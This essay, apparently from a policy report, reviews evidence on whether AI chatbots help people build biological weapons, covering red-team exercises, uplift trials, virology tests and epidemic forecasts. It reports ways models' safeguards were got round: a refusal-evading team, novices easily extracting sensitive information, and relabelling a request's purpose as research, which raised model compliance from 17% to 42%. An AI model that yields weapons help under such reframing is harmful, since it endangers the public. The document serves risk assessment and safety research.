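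Four specialists scored the plans for biological feasibility and four others for operational feasibility, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The overall score was the geometric mean of the two, √(biological × operational), because an attack needs both. A plan with a 9 for one and a 1 for the other would therefore get a 3, rather than the 5 that an ordinary average would give. Teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and teams without them 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. None of the plans would have given an attacker a workable basis.

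With only 12 teams, the exercise could have detected only a large effect. Its published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better. One of the chatbots also refused many detailed questions, so the result partly reflects the safeguards of 2023 rather than the models' knowledge. Mouton and colleagues added a team skilled at getting around refusals, and it wrote the highest-scoring plan, although fewer judges scored it. They found that its members had got most of their biology from scientific papers. Differences between teams seem to have mattered more than access to a chatbot.

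OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists in that half got a version that answered dangerous questions, which avoided the problem RAND's teams had met. Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks, which covered the stages of an attack from idea to release. Outside specialists scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

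GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. The correction reduces this risk by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison. Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to the correction because the results would have been significant without it.

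The critics had a point, because the correction makes false alarms rarer but causes researchers to miss more real effects, and in a safety test a missed effect may be the more serious mistake. OpenAI also warned against relying on statistical significance alone, and thought that the unrestricted model might help experts find information. It noticed that participants found published laboratory methods for dangerous pathogens more easily than it had expected. That reduces the risk that a chatbot adds, but it is a reason for concern about the risk that exists without one.

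### From alarm to reassurance

The change in tone soon led to a debate about law. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of technology, described the previous year's warnings. Experts had told policymakers that chatbots would make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, had told Congress that within a few years AI could greatly increase the number of people able to carry out a large biological attack. Some legislators cited the danger in calling for a federal agency to oversee AI developers, and some experts wanted to ban open-source models.

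ITIF contrasted these warnings with the two trials and a 2024 finding by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, that chatbots did not significantly increase the risk. ITIF concluded that the early proposals would have stifled innovation without addressing the real problems of biosecurity, and that policymakers should avoid "knee-jerk reactions" to new technology.

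The trials were a fair reason not to ban the models of 2023, but they were much weaker evidence about the later models that Amodei had warned about. Mouton and colleagues had written that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker. ITIF also overstated RAND's change of mind, since the preliminary report had not claimed a practical effect. ITIF quoted a RAND statement that current models "do not increase the risk" of an attack. Walsh thought this statement went too far because the exercise had tested only the writing of plans.

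The official view changed again within a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a panel of experts wrote for about 30 governments, found growing evidence that AI was lowering some barriers to biological and chemical weapons, for experts as well as novices. The panel could not determine the real-world effect, partly because some tests are illegal and governments keep much of the evidence secret. But models had improved so quickly on tests of relevant knowledge that the panel found it increasingly hard to rule out large risks from the next models.

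### Tests on which models beat virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, is one of the most widely cited tests. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in a virology laboratory, and many include images. Its designers left out explicitly hazardous material. Virologists who answered questions in their own specialties, with the internet but no chatbot, averaged about 22%, and OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of them. Developers do not all use the same questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 279-question version and gives results only for the 107 questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1%.

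The test's strict scoring helps explain why the experts scored only 22%. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and none of the false ones. A virologist who judged each of five statements correctly 75% of the time, with independent errors, would get about 24% of the questions right. The test is a good way to show that a model knows more than a specialist about these problems, but the experts' score doesn't measure how often virologists succeed at their work.

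Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices could get such knowledge out of a model. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, worked on longer computer-based tasks, either with models or without. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Across eight sets of tasks, access to models made novices 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Experts using only the internet had also taken four of the tests, and novices with models outperformed them on three. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

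These are large effects, but the models often scored higher alone than they did with a novice's help. Someone who knows nothing about virology can copy a model's answer, so a written test measures the model at least as much as the person. The written questions also went to only ten people, who knew when they were using a model and may have tried harder. The study does show that one objection from 2024, that a chatbot offers nothing beyond a search engine, no longer held for hard technical questions by mid-2025.

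### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The non-profit Active Site tested whether better answers lead to better laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 participants who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from the biological sciences. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with firewalls blocking chatbots. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

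The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They got a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of participants who completed all three tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

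Four of the 77 people who could use models (5.2%) completed the three tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions are counted as failures.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, 79.7% and 62.5% succeeded, a statistically significant difference. People with models also finished this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and the share of people who reached a given step was higher in the group with models for 21 of them.

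Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). This analysis deserves less weight than the measure they had registered, because they added it in response to how few people had finished the core tasks. But it uses much more of the data, and a modest benefit fits the evidence better than no benefit.

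The chat records help explain why the benefit was small. Models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants also made good use of other sources, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful. Aseptic technique, which keeps stray microbes out of a sample, is probably easier to learn by watching someone than by reading a description. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

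### What nine successes can exclude

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so chance strongly influenced the result. One more success with models and one fewer without them would have put the group with models ahead. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have done anything from cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to more than doubling it.

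The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of between about 2% and 13%, which rules out anything close to 40%. But the ratio between the two planned rates, 2.15, falls inside the confidence interval, so the trial cannot rule it out. The researchers calculated that a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of completing the tasks, and a 73% chance if models had tripled them.

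The trial gives regulators good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 could not turn a typical novice into a competent laboratory worker in eight weeks, but little evidence that they added no risk. Doubling even a very small chance of success doubles the expected harm from each attempt.

Developers had also replaced all of the study's models by late 2026. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended. A model that makes fewer mistakes with DNA sequences would remove one of the obstacles that stopped people in 2025, but people would still need manual skill in the lab. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate, because newer tools are better at biology and people are learning to use them.

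Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, discusses it in a post for METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models. He thinks it was worth doing partly because its results surprised most of the specialists and superforecasters, whose predictions Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. It also gave the first good measure of how well novices do without AI. But a team of four spent more than a year on it, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti wants large trials about every six months, with quicker written tests for each new model in between. He adds that this works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable.

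The trial cost $1.9 million, a small sum for an AI company. But Walsh had pointed out in 2024 that a company that tests its own model has a conflict of interest, while an independent group may not get access to unreleased or unrestricted versions. Active Site's arrangement was a compromise in which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board but had no authority over the design.

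### Whether practical skill is still a barrier

Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but could not make an effective biological weapon, and many analysts attribute this partly to a lack of tacit knowledge. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. It claims that a model can put into words most of what a person needs to know, and that assessments that assume otherwise create a false sense of security. Brent and McKelvey both work with RAND, so their disagreement with the 2024 trial's reassuring conclusion is partly internal to RAND.

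*Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025) supports its case with the example of a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself to make explosives for an attack in 2011, and with past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses. It also reports questioning three models from 2024, all of which, in its assessment, gave accurate guidance on recovering a known virus in the laboratory. The paper's first version adds that the usual tests overlook how much a model could help someone who already has some skill.

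The Norwegian case is not strong evidence about biology because making explosives is chemistry, which Richard Danzig thought was easier than biology to learn from a recipe. The conversations with the models are more relevant, but nobody tested the instructions in a laboratory. The staff of the Soviet anthrax plant in Kazakhstan needed more than complete documents, though Brent and McKelvey could fairly reply that a chatbot, unlike a document, can answer questions.

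Another RAND study, Persaud, Lee and colleagues' *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (2025), found that a model could give relevant step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures. The researchers were also testing software to grade such answers, and wanted a more rigorous study of its accuracy before drawing firm conclusions. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), which several RAND researchers helped to write, describes tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory of how well GPT-4o could assist people with standard biological experiments. The kind of help that Brent and McKelvey fear requires relevant instructions, but a person still has to carry them out.

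Sceptics think that information was never the main obstacle. Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence available in late 2024 and found that no study with an internet control group had shown a statistically significant increase in risk. They describe finding information as an early step in an attack, followed by making, testing and releasing the agent. These later steps require equipment, materials and training, and some estimates suggest that only 30,000 people have the necessary skills and access. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, likewise expected a lack of tacit knowledge and equipment to hinder most people who tried to use AI in biotechnology.

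The sceptics' argument is incomplete because later obstacles keep an attacker's overall chance of success low without making the chatbot's contribution any smaller in proportion. For example, an attacker might have a 40% chance of finding the right information and a one in 1,000 chance of completing everything else. If a chatbot raised the 40% to 80%, the overall chance would double from 0.04% to 0.08%, though it would still be tiny.

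That calculation treats the links as independent, but they probably aren't. People who can manage the laboratory work are mostly trained biologists, who already know how to find the information. If chatbots mainly help people who would fail at the next stage anyway, the overall chance of success hardly changes. This is a better argument for the sceptics, but it holds only while chatbots are of little help in the later stages and of little help to people who already have skills.

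Active Site's results partly support each side. More than half of the control group managed to grow cells using only the internet, though the researchers had expected this to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. That supports Brent and McKelvey's claim that people can pick up practical skills without a teacher. But hardly anyone completed all three tasks, even with unlimited attempts and chatbots that had done very well on written tests. Some of the trouble in the assembly task came from models giving wrong facts rather than from poor manual skill, so part of the barrier that sceptics rely on may weaken as models improve.

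The dispute also concerns which people to study. An experienced biologist can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, so the same model might help a biologist more than a beginner. In OpenAI's trial, the biologists gained more than the students, but they also had the less restricted model. Anthropic has reported notable uplift in its own trials of written planning. Righetti wants researchers to start designing trials with teams of experts, but such teams are harder to recruit, and their success is harder to judge when the task has no established answer.

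### What models are willing to tell an attacker

A chatbot's knowledge helps an attacker only if the chatbot shares it. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reported a test of whether 27 models would do so, the test that Peter Bergen cited as a reason to take the new warnings seriously. It covered terrorism in general, including explosives, firearms and attack planning, as well as chemical and biological weapons. The testers graded nearly 2,500 answers to single questions in English. They did not try again after a refusal, so a persistent user might well get more information.

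Adam Hadley, the group's director, explains the scoring in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center. For each request, software ran the equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time. Graders then judged how much the model's answer added to this. About a third of the answers gave usable help beyond that baseline. Models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they began by refusing but then supplied the content.

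The overall figure is weak evidence about biological weapons. Fifteen models went beyond public information, but that count covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons together. Nine models gave accurate and usable detail. Hadley's only example of such detail concerns explosives, so the published results do not show whether any model gave real help with a biological weapon. The sample also included two open-weight models with their safety training removed. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, which raised the average.

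The test is more useful as a measure of safeguards. When the testers changed only the stated purpose of a request, from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. A model that relies on the stated purpose will often misjudge who is asking, since an attacker can lie and a scientist may have good reasons to ask. Active Site had switched off the safety filters to learn how much the models could help in a laboratory. Tech Against Terrorism left most models as their developers had released them, but tested no laboratory work. Neither test measured how often an attacker could both get past the safeguards and use the answer.

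### Why the scores diverge, and what they leave out

A written test gives a model a clear question that an expert has composed in technical language. A novice in a laboratory often does not know what has gone wrong, and so cannot ask that question. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices also fail to notice wrong answers, which an expert would discard. Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory, where each step depends on earlier ones, than on a test, where a wrong answer loses one mark. A contaminated sample can ruin a week's work, and people who never succeeded at growing cells could not go on to produce the virus.

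Even Active Site's trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The participants had a stocked laboratory and did not have to buy equipment or set it up. They did each task separately, and some tasks were simpler than the real work. They also had no reason to hide their work, whereas an attacker would have to get dangerous material without alerting a supplier or the police, and then work in secret for months. RAND's teams and OpenAI's participants considered some of these problems, but only on paper.

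The trials also leave out release, a stage at which attackers have failed before. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, of which only 36, or about 0.017%, used a biological weapon (their report misprints the percentage as 0.0001%). Those 36 attacks killed about nine people in all, an average of 0.25 per attack.

Other features of the trials put the volunteers at a disadvantage compared with a real attacker. They worked alone for four hours a day, while an attacker might have colleagues, more money and years to practise. They were also ordinary people who had answered an advertisement, whereas a terrorist group could choose its most capable members. Nobody has measured how far these advantages offset the obstacles missing from the trials, so the 5.2% success rate does not set an upper or lower limit on an attacker's chances.

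These trials do not measure whether chatbots make people more likely to attempt an attack. Tech Against Terrorism's records list more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, with links to more than 70 deaths. This is decent evidence that violent people use chatbots, but it does not show that the chatbots changed the outcome or that any of the cases involved biology. Hadley worries less about a single dangerous answer than about long conversations in which a chatbot eases someone's doubts and treats the project as serious. If such conversations doubled the number of people who attempted an attack, the expected harm would double even if each attempt was no more likely to succeed. A trial that recruits people to play the attackers would not detect this change.

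## Forecasts of an epidemic caused with AI's help

A laboratory trial can show whether chatbots make novices more skilful, but not how likely someone is to start an epidemic with a chatbot's help. That also depends on how many people would try, how many the police would stop, and how far the disease would spread. Since 2025, researchers have estimated these quantities with models and surveys. In their central forecasts, the risk of a human-caused epidemic is 0.1–0.3% a year, rising to 0.6–1.5% if AI models become much more useful to attackers. AI experts surveyed about a broader set of catastrophes gave a far higher figure.

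### A model of the lone attacker

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the AI policy non-profit GovAI, models attacks by one to five people acting without orders from a terrorist organisation or a state. Righetti chose attackers like these because states and well-funded groups may already be able to make a virus that could cause an epidemic, so AI would change their prospects less. The model counts an outbreak as an epidemic if a contagious disease kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The estimate therefore leaves out groups the size of Aum Shinrikyo, and weapons that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax.

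The model sorts people into three groups by education. For each group it calculates

attacks a year = people × share able to make the virus × share who overcome the practical obstacles × share who would try that year

It then adds the groups and multiplies the total by the chance that an attack causes an epidemic (about 20%) and by the deaths in an epidemic (about 2.5 million). The table gives the central values, with arrows marking any changes in a scenario where AI models help attackers. The last row is the product of the other four.

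| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Overcome the practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attacks a year | 0.0059 → 0.0117 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

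Among the biologists, 150,000 × 20% × 65% gives 19,500 people who could carry out an attack. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, the model gives 0.0059 attacks a year, or one every 170 years. The total for all three groups is 0.0079 attacks a year. If each attack has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, the annual risk is 0.16%. With AI help, the total rises to 0.056 attacks a year and the risk to 1.1%. The published results are 0.15% and 1.05%.

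The third row of the model's summary tables is mislabeled as the share of people who would "still be caught" or stopped. The detailed estimates show that it is the share who would succeed. Following the main summary's label in this calculation would wrongly give 0.17% without AI help and 2.4% with it.

Righetti's published figures are medians from a computer simulation that drew each input at random from a range of plausible values, multiplied the inputs, and repeated this 100,000 times. They can therefore differ from the hand calculation, which multiplies the central values. The gap is small for the chance of an epidemic, and rounding alone could explain it. The gap is much larger for deaths. Multiplying 1.05% by 2.5 million gives about 26,000 deaths a year, but the published figure is 14,000, up from 2,000 without AI help. This is because the simulated epidemics mostly kill between 100,000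 and 10 million people, and the largest ones raise the average far above the median.

A regulator comparing harm with cost needs the average. If three equally credible analysts put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% a year, the median is 0.1%, but the regulator should act on the average, which is 3.4%. Fitting a lognormal curve, the usual choice for skewed quantities like these, to the published medians and ranges gives averages of about 2.6% a year and nearly 60,000 deaths in the AI scenario. These averages are rough and depend mostly on the extreme upper end of the range, where there is the least evidence. Still, the model's figure for "expected deaths" is well below the expected value in the usual statistical sense.

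The 90% ranges are wide, at 0.02–1.4% a year without AI help and 0.15–12.75% with it. The two estimates share most of their uncertainty. For example, both are low if hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic. The overlap between the ranges therefore does not mean AI help might make no difference, and the sevenfold increase is probably less uncertain than either estimate.

### Where the inputs come from

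The number of people is the best supported input. Righetti took it from American degree statistics, adjusted it for wealth, and scaled it up to the world. He estimated the share of these people able to make a virus from an expert survey, earlier published judgements, and error rates in other technical work such as surgery. The benchmark was an influenza virus, which specialists consider easier to make than smallpox.

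To estimate the chance of overcoming the practical obstacles, he looked at how often people succeed at other difficult crimes. In a database of 581 attempts by non-state actors to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 45% succeeded, but only 10 of the 48 individuals seeking biological agents did. Thieves succeeded in 18 of 23 elaborate heists. Of 32 plots to assassinate an American president since the Second World War, two injured their target. Depending on the comparison, the estimate could be almost anywhere between 6% and 80%.

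Righetti then raised the estimate for novices, because anyone who had managed the laboratory work would probably be unusually capable. Mueller's nuclear calculation left out this kind of correlation. Righetti writes that he raised the estimate to 50%, but the figure in his tables is 26%. With 50%, the hand calculation gives about 0.2% without AI help and 2% with it. There is a smaller discrepancy in his estimate of the chance that an attack causes an epidemic. Its three components multiply to 16%, which he rounded up to 20%.

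The share who would try to start an epidemic is mostly guesswork. Among past cases, about two science graduates in 30 years seemed likely to have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could, which Righetti converted to roughly 0.01 per million people a year. He got roughly 0.1 per million by assuming that attempts to start an epidemic might be about as common worldwide as publicly known attempts to kill a president are among Americans. His figure for graduates, 0.03 per million, is about midway between the two on a logarithmic scale.

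The rate of 0.03 per million a year may be high. Applied to all 20 million science graduates, it would mean 0.6 serious attempts a year, or 18 in 30 years, whereas the past cases yielded about two. Righetti reasonably argues that the public record misses many plots. It shows about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year in the country intend to use it. The rate might also be higher among the few graduates able to succeed than among graduates in general.

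The expert survey was little help on this input. Some respondents' answers implied that up to 100 per million biologists would try each year. In the model, that rate would produce about two attacks a year and an epidemic every two or three years, which has not happened. Righetti was right to treat the survey as an upper limit, but it is worrying that specialists gave such answers about the input that most affects the result.

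### What moves the answer most

The forecast multiplies its inputs together, so doubling any input that applies to everyone doubles the result, and the input with the widest range affects the result most. The estimated chance that an attack causes an epidemic ranges from 10% to 40%, a factor of four. The estimated share of biologists who would try an attack ranges from 0.03 to 3 per million, a factor of 100. Righetti identifies this share and the size of the largest epidemics as the main sources of uncertainty.

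The assumption about biologists also makes AI's relative contribution look smaller. Biologists make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model but account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI help, partly because Righetti assumes that they are ten times as likely to try as other graduates. He reasons that they know more about what is possible and are more likely to succeed, and he cites Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters case. If biologists were no more likely to try than other graduates, the risk would fall to about 0.05% without AI help but only to 0.9% with it. AI would then multiply the risk by 17 instead of seven.

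The AI scenario assumes worrying results from two imagined trials. In one, AI models enable an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. In the other, graduates with AI models write attack plans that judges score at 7 out of 9, about twice the score of RAND's internet-only teams. The second result does not change any number in the forecasting model, because Righetti assumes that better planning would be cancelled out by the lower average ability of the people who now got through the laboratory stage.

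The laboratory result on its own raises the risk from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti adds that the same models would double biologists' success and make everyone else ten times as likely to succeed, which raises the risk to 0.68%. He then assumes that twice as many graduates and other non-biologists would try if attacks were easier, which raises it to 1.1%. So nearly half of the increase comes from a guess about motivation that neither trial would test.

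The guess is plausible. An article for the Combating Terrorism Center argues that terrorists have historically favoured technologies that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. This is usually a reason to doubt that they would use biology, but it also implies that more of them would consider a virus if AI made one cheap and reliable to produce. However, Righetti cites research suggesting that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State did not give more thought to biological weapons after COVID-19 showed the world what a virus can do. Loners may respond differently from organisations.

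Success also depends on how long attackers persist. Righetti estimates that about a third of attackers who put in at least a month of work would last three months, and 8% would last a year. The median respondent to the expert survey gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of making the virus after three months and a 7% chance after a year. Most of the graduates who succeed are therefore the few who persist for a year or more. To raise the overall success rate much, a model would have to help people who would otherwise give up within three to six months.

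Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial of novices is the closest thing to a test of the AI scenario's assumption about graduates, though its tasks were easier than making an influenza virus and the time was shorter. The scenario raises graduates' chance of success by 10 percentage points, making them 11 times as likely to succeed. The trial's results are compatible with a rise of at most about 7 points. For the models of mid-2025, they rule out an increase to more than about 2.6 times the original chance, but not a doubling. In Righetti's model, doubling graduates' chance of success while changing nothing else raises the risk only from 0.16% to 0.19%.

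Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own inputs. Their median forecasts were 0.1% a year without AI help and 0.6% with it. This is some evidence that Righetti's inputs are not unusual, but the reviewers read a draft containing his estimates before giving their own, so they may have anchored on them. The medians also don't show how much the reviewers disagreed. For several inputs, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's.

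### What a larger panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of laboratory problems. The superforecasters gave similar estimates.

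These figures do not independently confirm Righetti's, because he used the same survey as evidence for several of his inputs. The institute also asked about a different event, "human-caused" epidemics, a term that in its follow-up survey covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The term also includes epidemics caused by states and large groups, so the institute's 0.3% is unsurprisingly higher than his 0.15%.

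Most participants did not expect a model to match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that the model had matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey implied that the median specialist should now put the risk at 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed a different group of forecasters later that year, the median was still 0.3%.

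The two groups answered slightly different questions, so the comparison is loose. A likely explanation is that people who imagined a model beating virologists also imagined that AI had transformed laboratory work. A model then reached that test score without the wider transformation. A forecast that depends on a milestone also depends on the other changes people expect to come with it, so it can be out of date as soon as the milestone is reached.

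The median specialist in the survey put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. In the institute's description of this scenario, developers must also keep the weights of frontier models private, so the forecast gives little indication of the risk in a world with powerful open-weight models.

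### How forecasters reacted to the laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues ran the later survey, which asked 77 people to predict the results of Active Site's trial before they came out. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices to complete the core tasks with only the internet and 27% to complete them with AI models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, though they presumably knew the work best. The 30 superforecasters did better, with medians of 8% and 16%, but they also expected models to double the success rate. The groups were small, so some of the difference between them could be due to chance.

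The earlier panel underestimated how soon AI would score highly on written tests, while this one expected better laboratory work too soon. Specialists therefore seem to have misjudged how much practical help comes with a given amount of knowledge, rather than simply overestimating or underestimating AI.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and again estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty did not change their estimates, 26 lowered them and nine raised them.

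A small change is reasonable because the trial was small and concerned novices, while the forecast also covered accidents, states and trained biologists. The forecasters lowered their estimates of novices' ability to make a complete virus much more than their estimates of the chance of an outbreak, which makes sense if they think novices cause little of the risk.

The forecasters' answers about a hypothetical repeat of the trial support this reading. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of people with models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. These points lie almost on a straight line, which gives a risk of about 0.2% if nobody succeeded. Forecasters therefore seem to think that roughly 0.2 percentage points of the risk come from sources other than novices who use chatbots.

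The original forecast, however, does not fit these same answers. On that line, someone who expects 27% of novices to succeed should put the risk at about 0.8%. Before the trial, the median forecasts were 27% for novice success and 0.3% for the risk. These medians may come from different people, and the imaginary trial used newer models, so the figures need not match exactly. Even so, it looks as if many forecasters started from a conventional figure of about 0.3% and adjusted it for each scenario. If so, their original risk estimate never fully reflected the high success rate they expected, and there was little to subtract when novices did worse.

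The revision is also hard to attribute to the trial alone, because the forecasters had seen one another's estimates as well as the results. The 15 people who had predicted the results best had the least reason to change their minds, yet their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, a larger proportional drop than the whole group's. The range of forecasts also narrowed considerably, which Parry and colleagues regard as growing consensus, but some of the narrowing may just be people moving towards the middle of the group.

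On balance, the small revision of the median from 0.3% to 0.2% seems reasonable, and the starting figure is the weaker part. The middle half of the answers in the first survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, which is much wider than the change in the median.

The forecasters expect slow progress, with 7% of novices succeeding with models in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030. Another trial could check these predictions within months, but no one can check the outbreak forecast that quickly.

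### A much higher figure from AI experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and can revise their answers in later rounds. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21% over five years (95% confidence interval 15.1–27.5%). They put it at 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

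The table compares this with the other forecasts, assuming that the Delphi risk is the same every year.

| Forecast | Event | Figure as given | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone attacker causes an epidemic that kills over 10,000 | 0.15% a year, or 1.05% with AI help | The same |
| Forecasting Research Institute | People cause an epidemic that kills over 100,000 | 0.3% in 2028, or 1.5% if models match top virologists | The same |
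| Parry and colleagues | People cause an outbreak that kills at least 100,000 or costs $1 trillion | 0.3% in 2028 before the trial, 0.2% after | The same |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI weapons or cyberattacks kill over 1 million, cost over $100 billion, or do comparable harm | 21% in five years, or 12% with precautions | 4.6%, or 2.5% |

The Delphi experts' probability is about 15 times the Institute's, even though their event has a death threshold ten times as high. Much of the difference probably comes from the definition. Their category includes cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and use by states, and an event can qualify on financial loss alone. At Righetti's value of $8.75 million per life, a million deaths would be equivalent to $8.75 trillion, almost 90 times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on different kinds of harm. One could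 have estimated the risk of a very expensive cyberattack, and another the risk of a plague.

The format may also have raised the figure. Experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert with no idea could divide it evenly, giving 20% to catastrophe, much as respondents to the Lugar survey seem to have written 50% when they did not know. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the answers were not even across the levels and other risks scored lower. The study also reports the mean of the experts' answers, which a few very high forecasts can raise, whereas the two epidemic surveys report medians.

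The experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks in the study, including false information and environmental harm. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks this way, because the risks are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts to estimate the total. They describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The study is more useful for ranking risks than for setting a probability, though three of the top risks have the same average severity.

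### Forecasts without a probability

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examine how civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of great-power war could make catastrophic terrorism worse as AI improves. They break the expected harm into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of an attack, then judge in words how each would change, without giving an overall probability. For example, they consider it likely that AI-assisted planning will increase both attempts and successes, but see only a "realistic possibility" that it will make attacks more severe, because the physical obstacles remain.

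The wording comes from a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which "likely" means a probability of 55–75%. Here, that is the probability that a rate will rise at all, whether by 1% or tenfold. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which prevents anyone from using their result in a break-even calculation.

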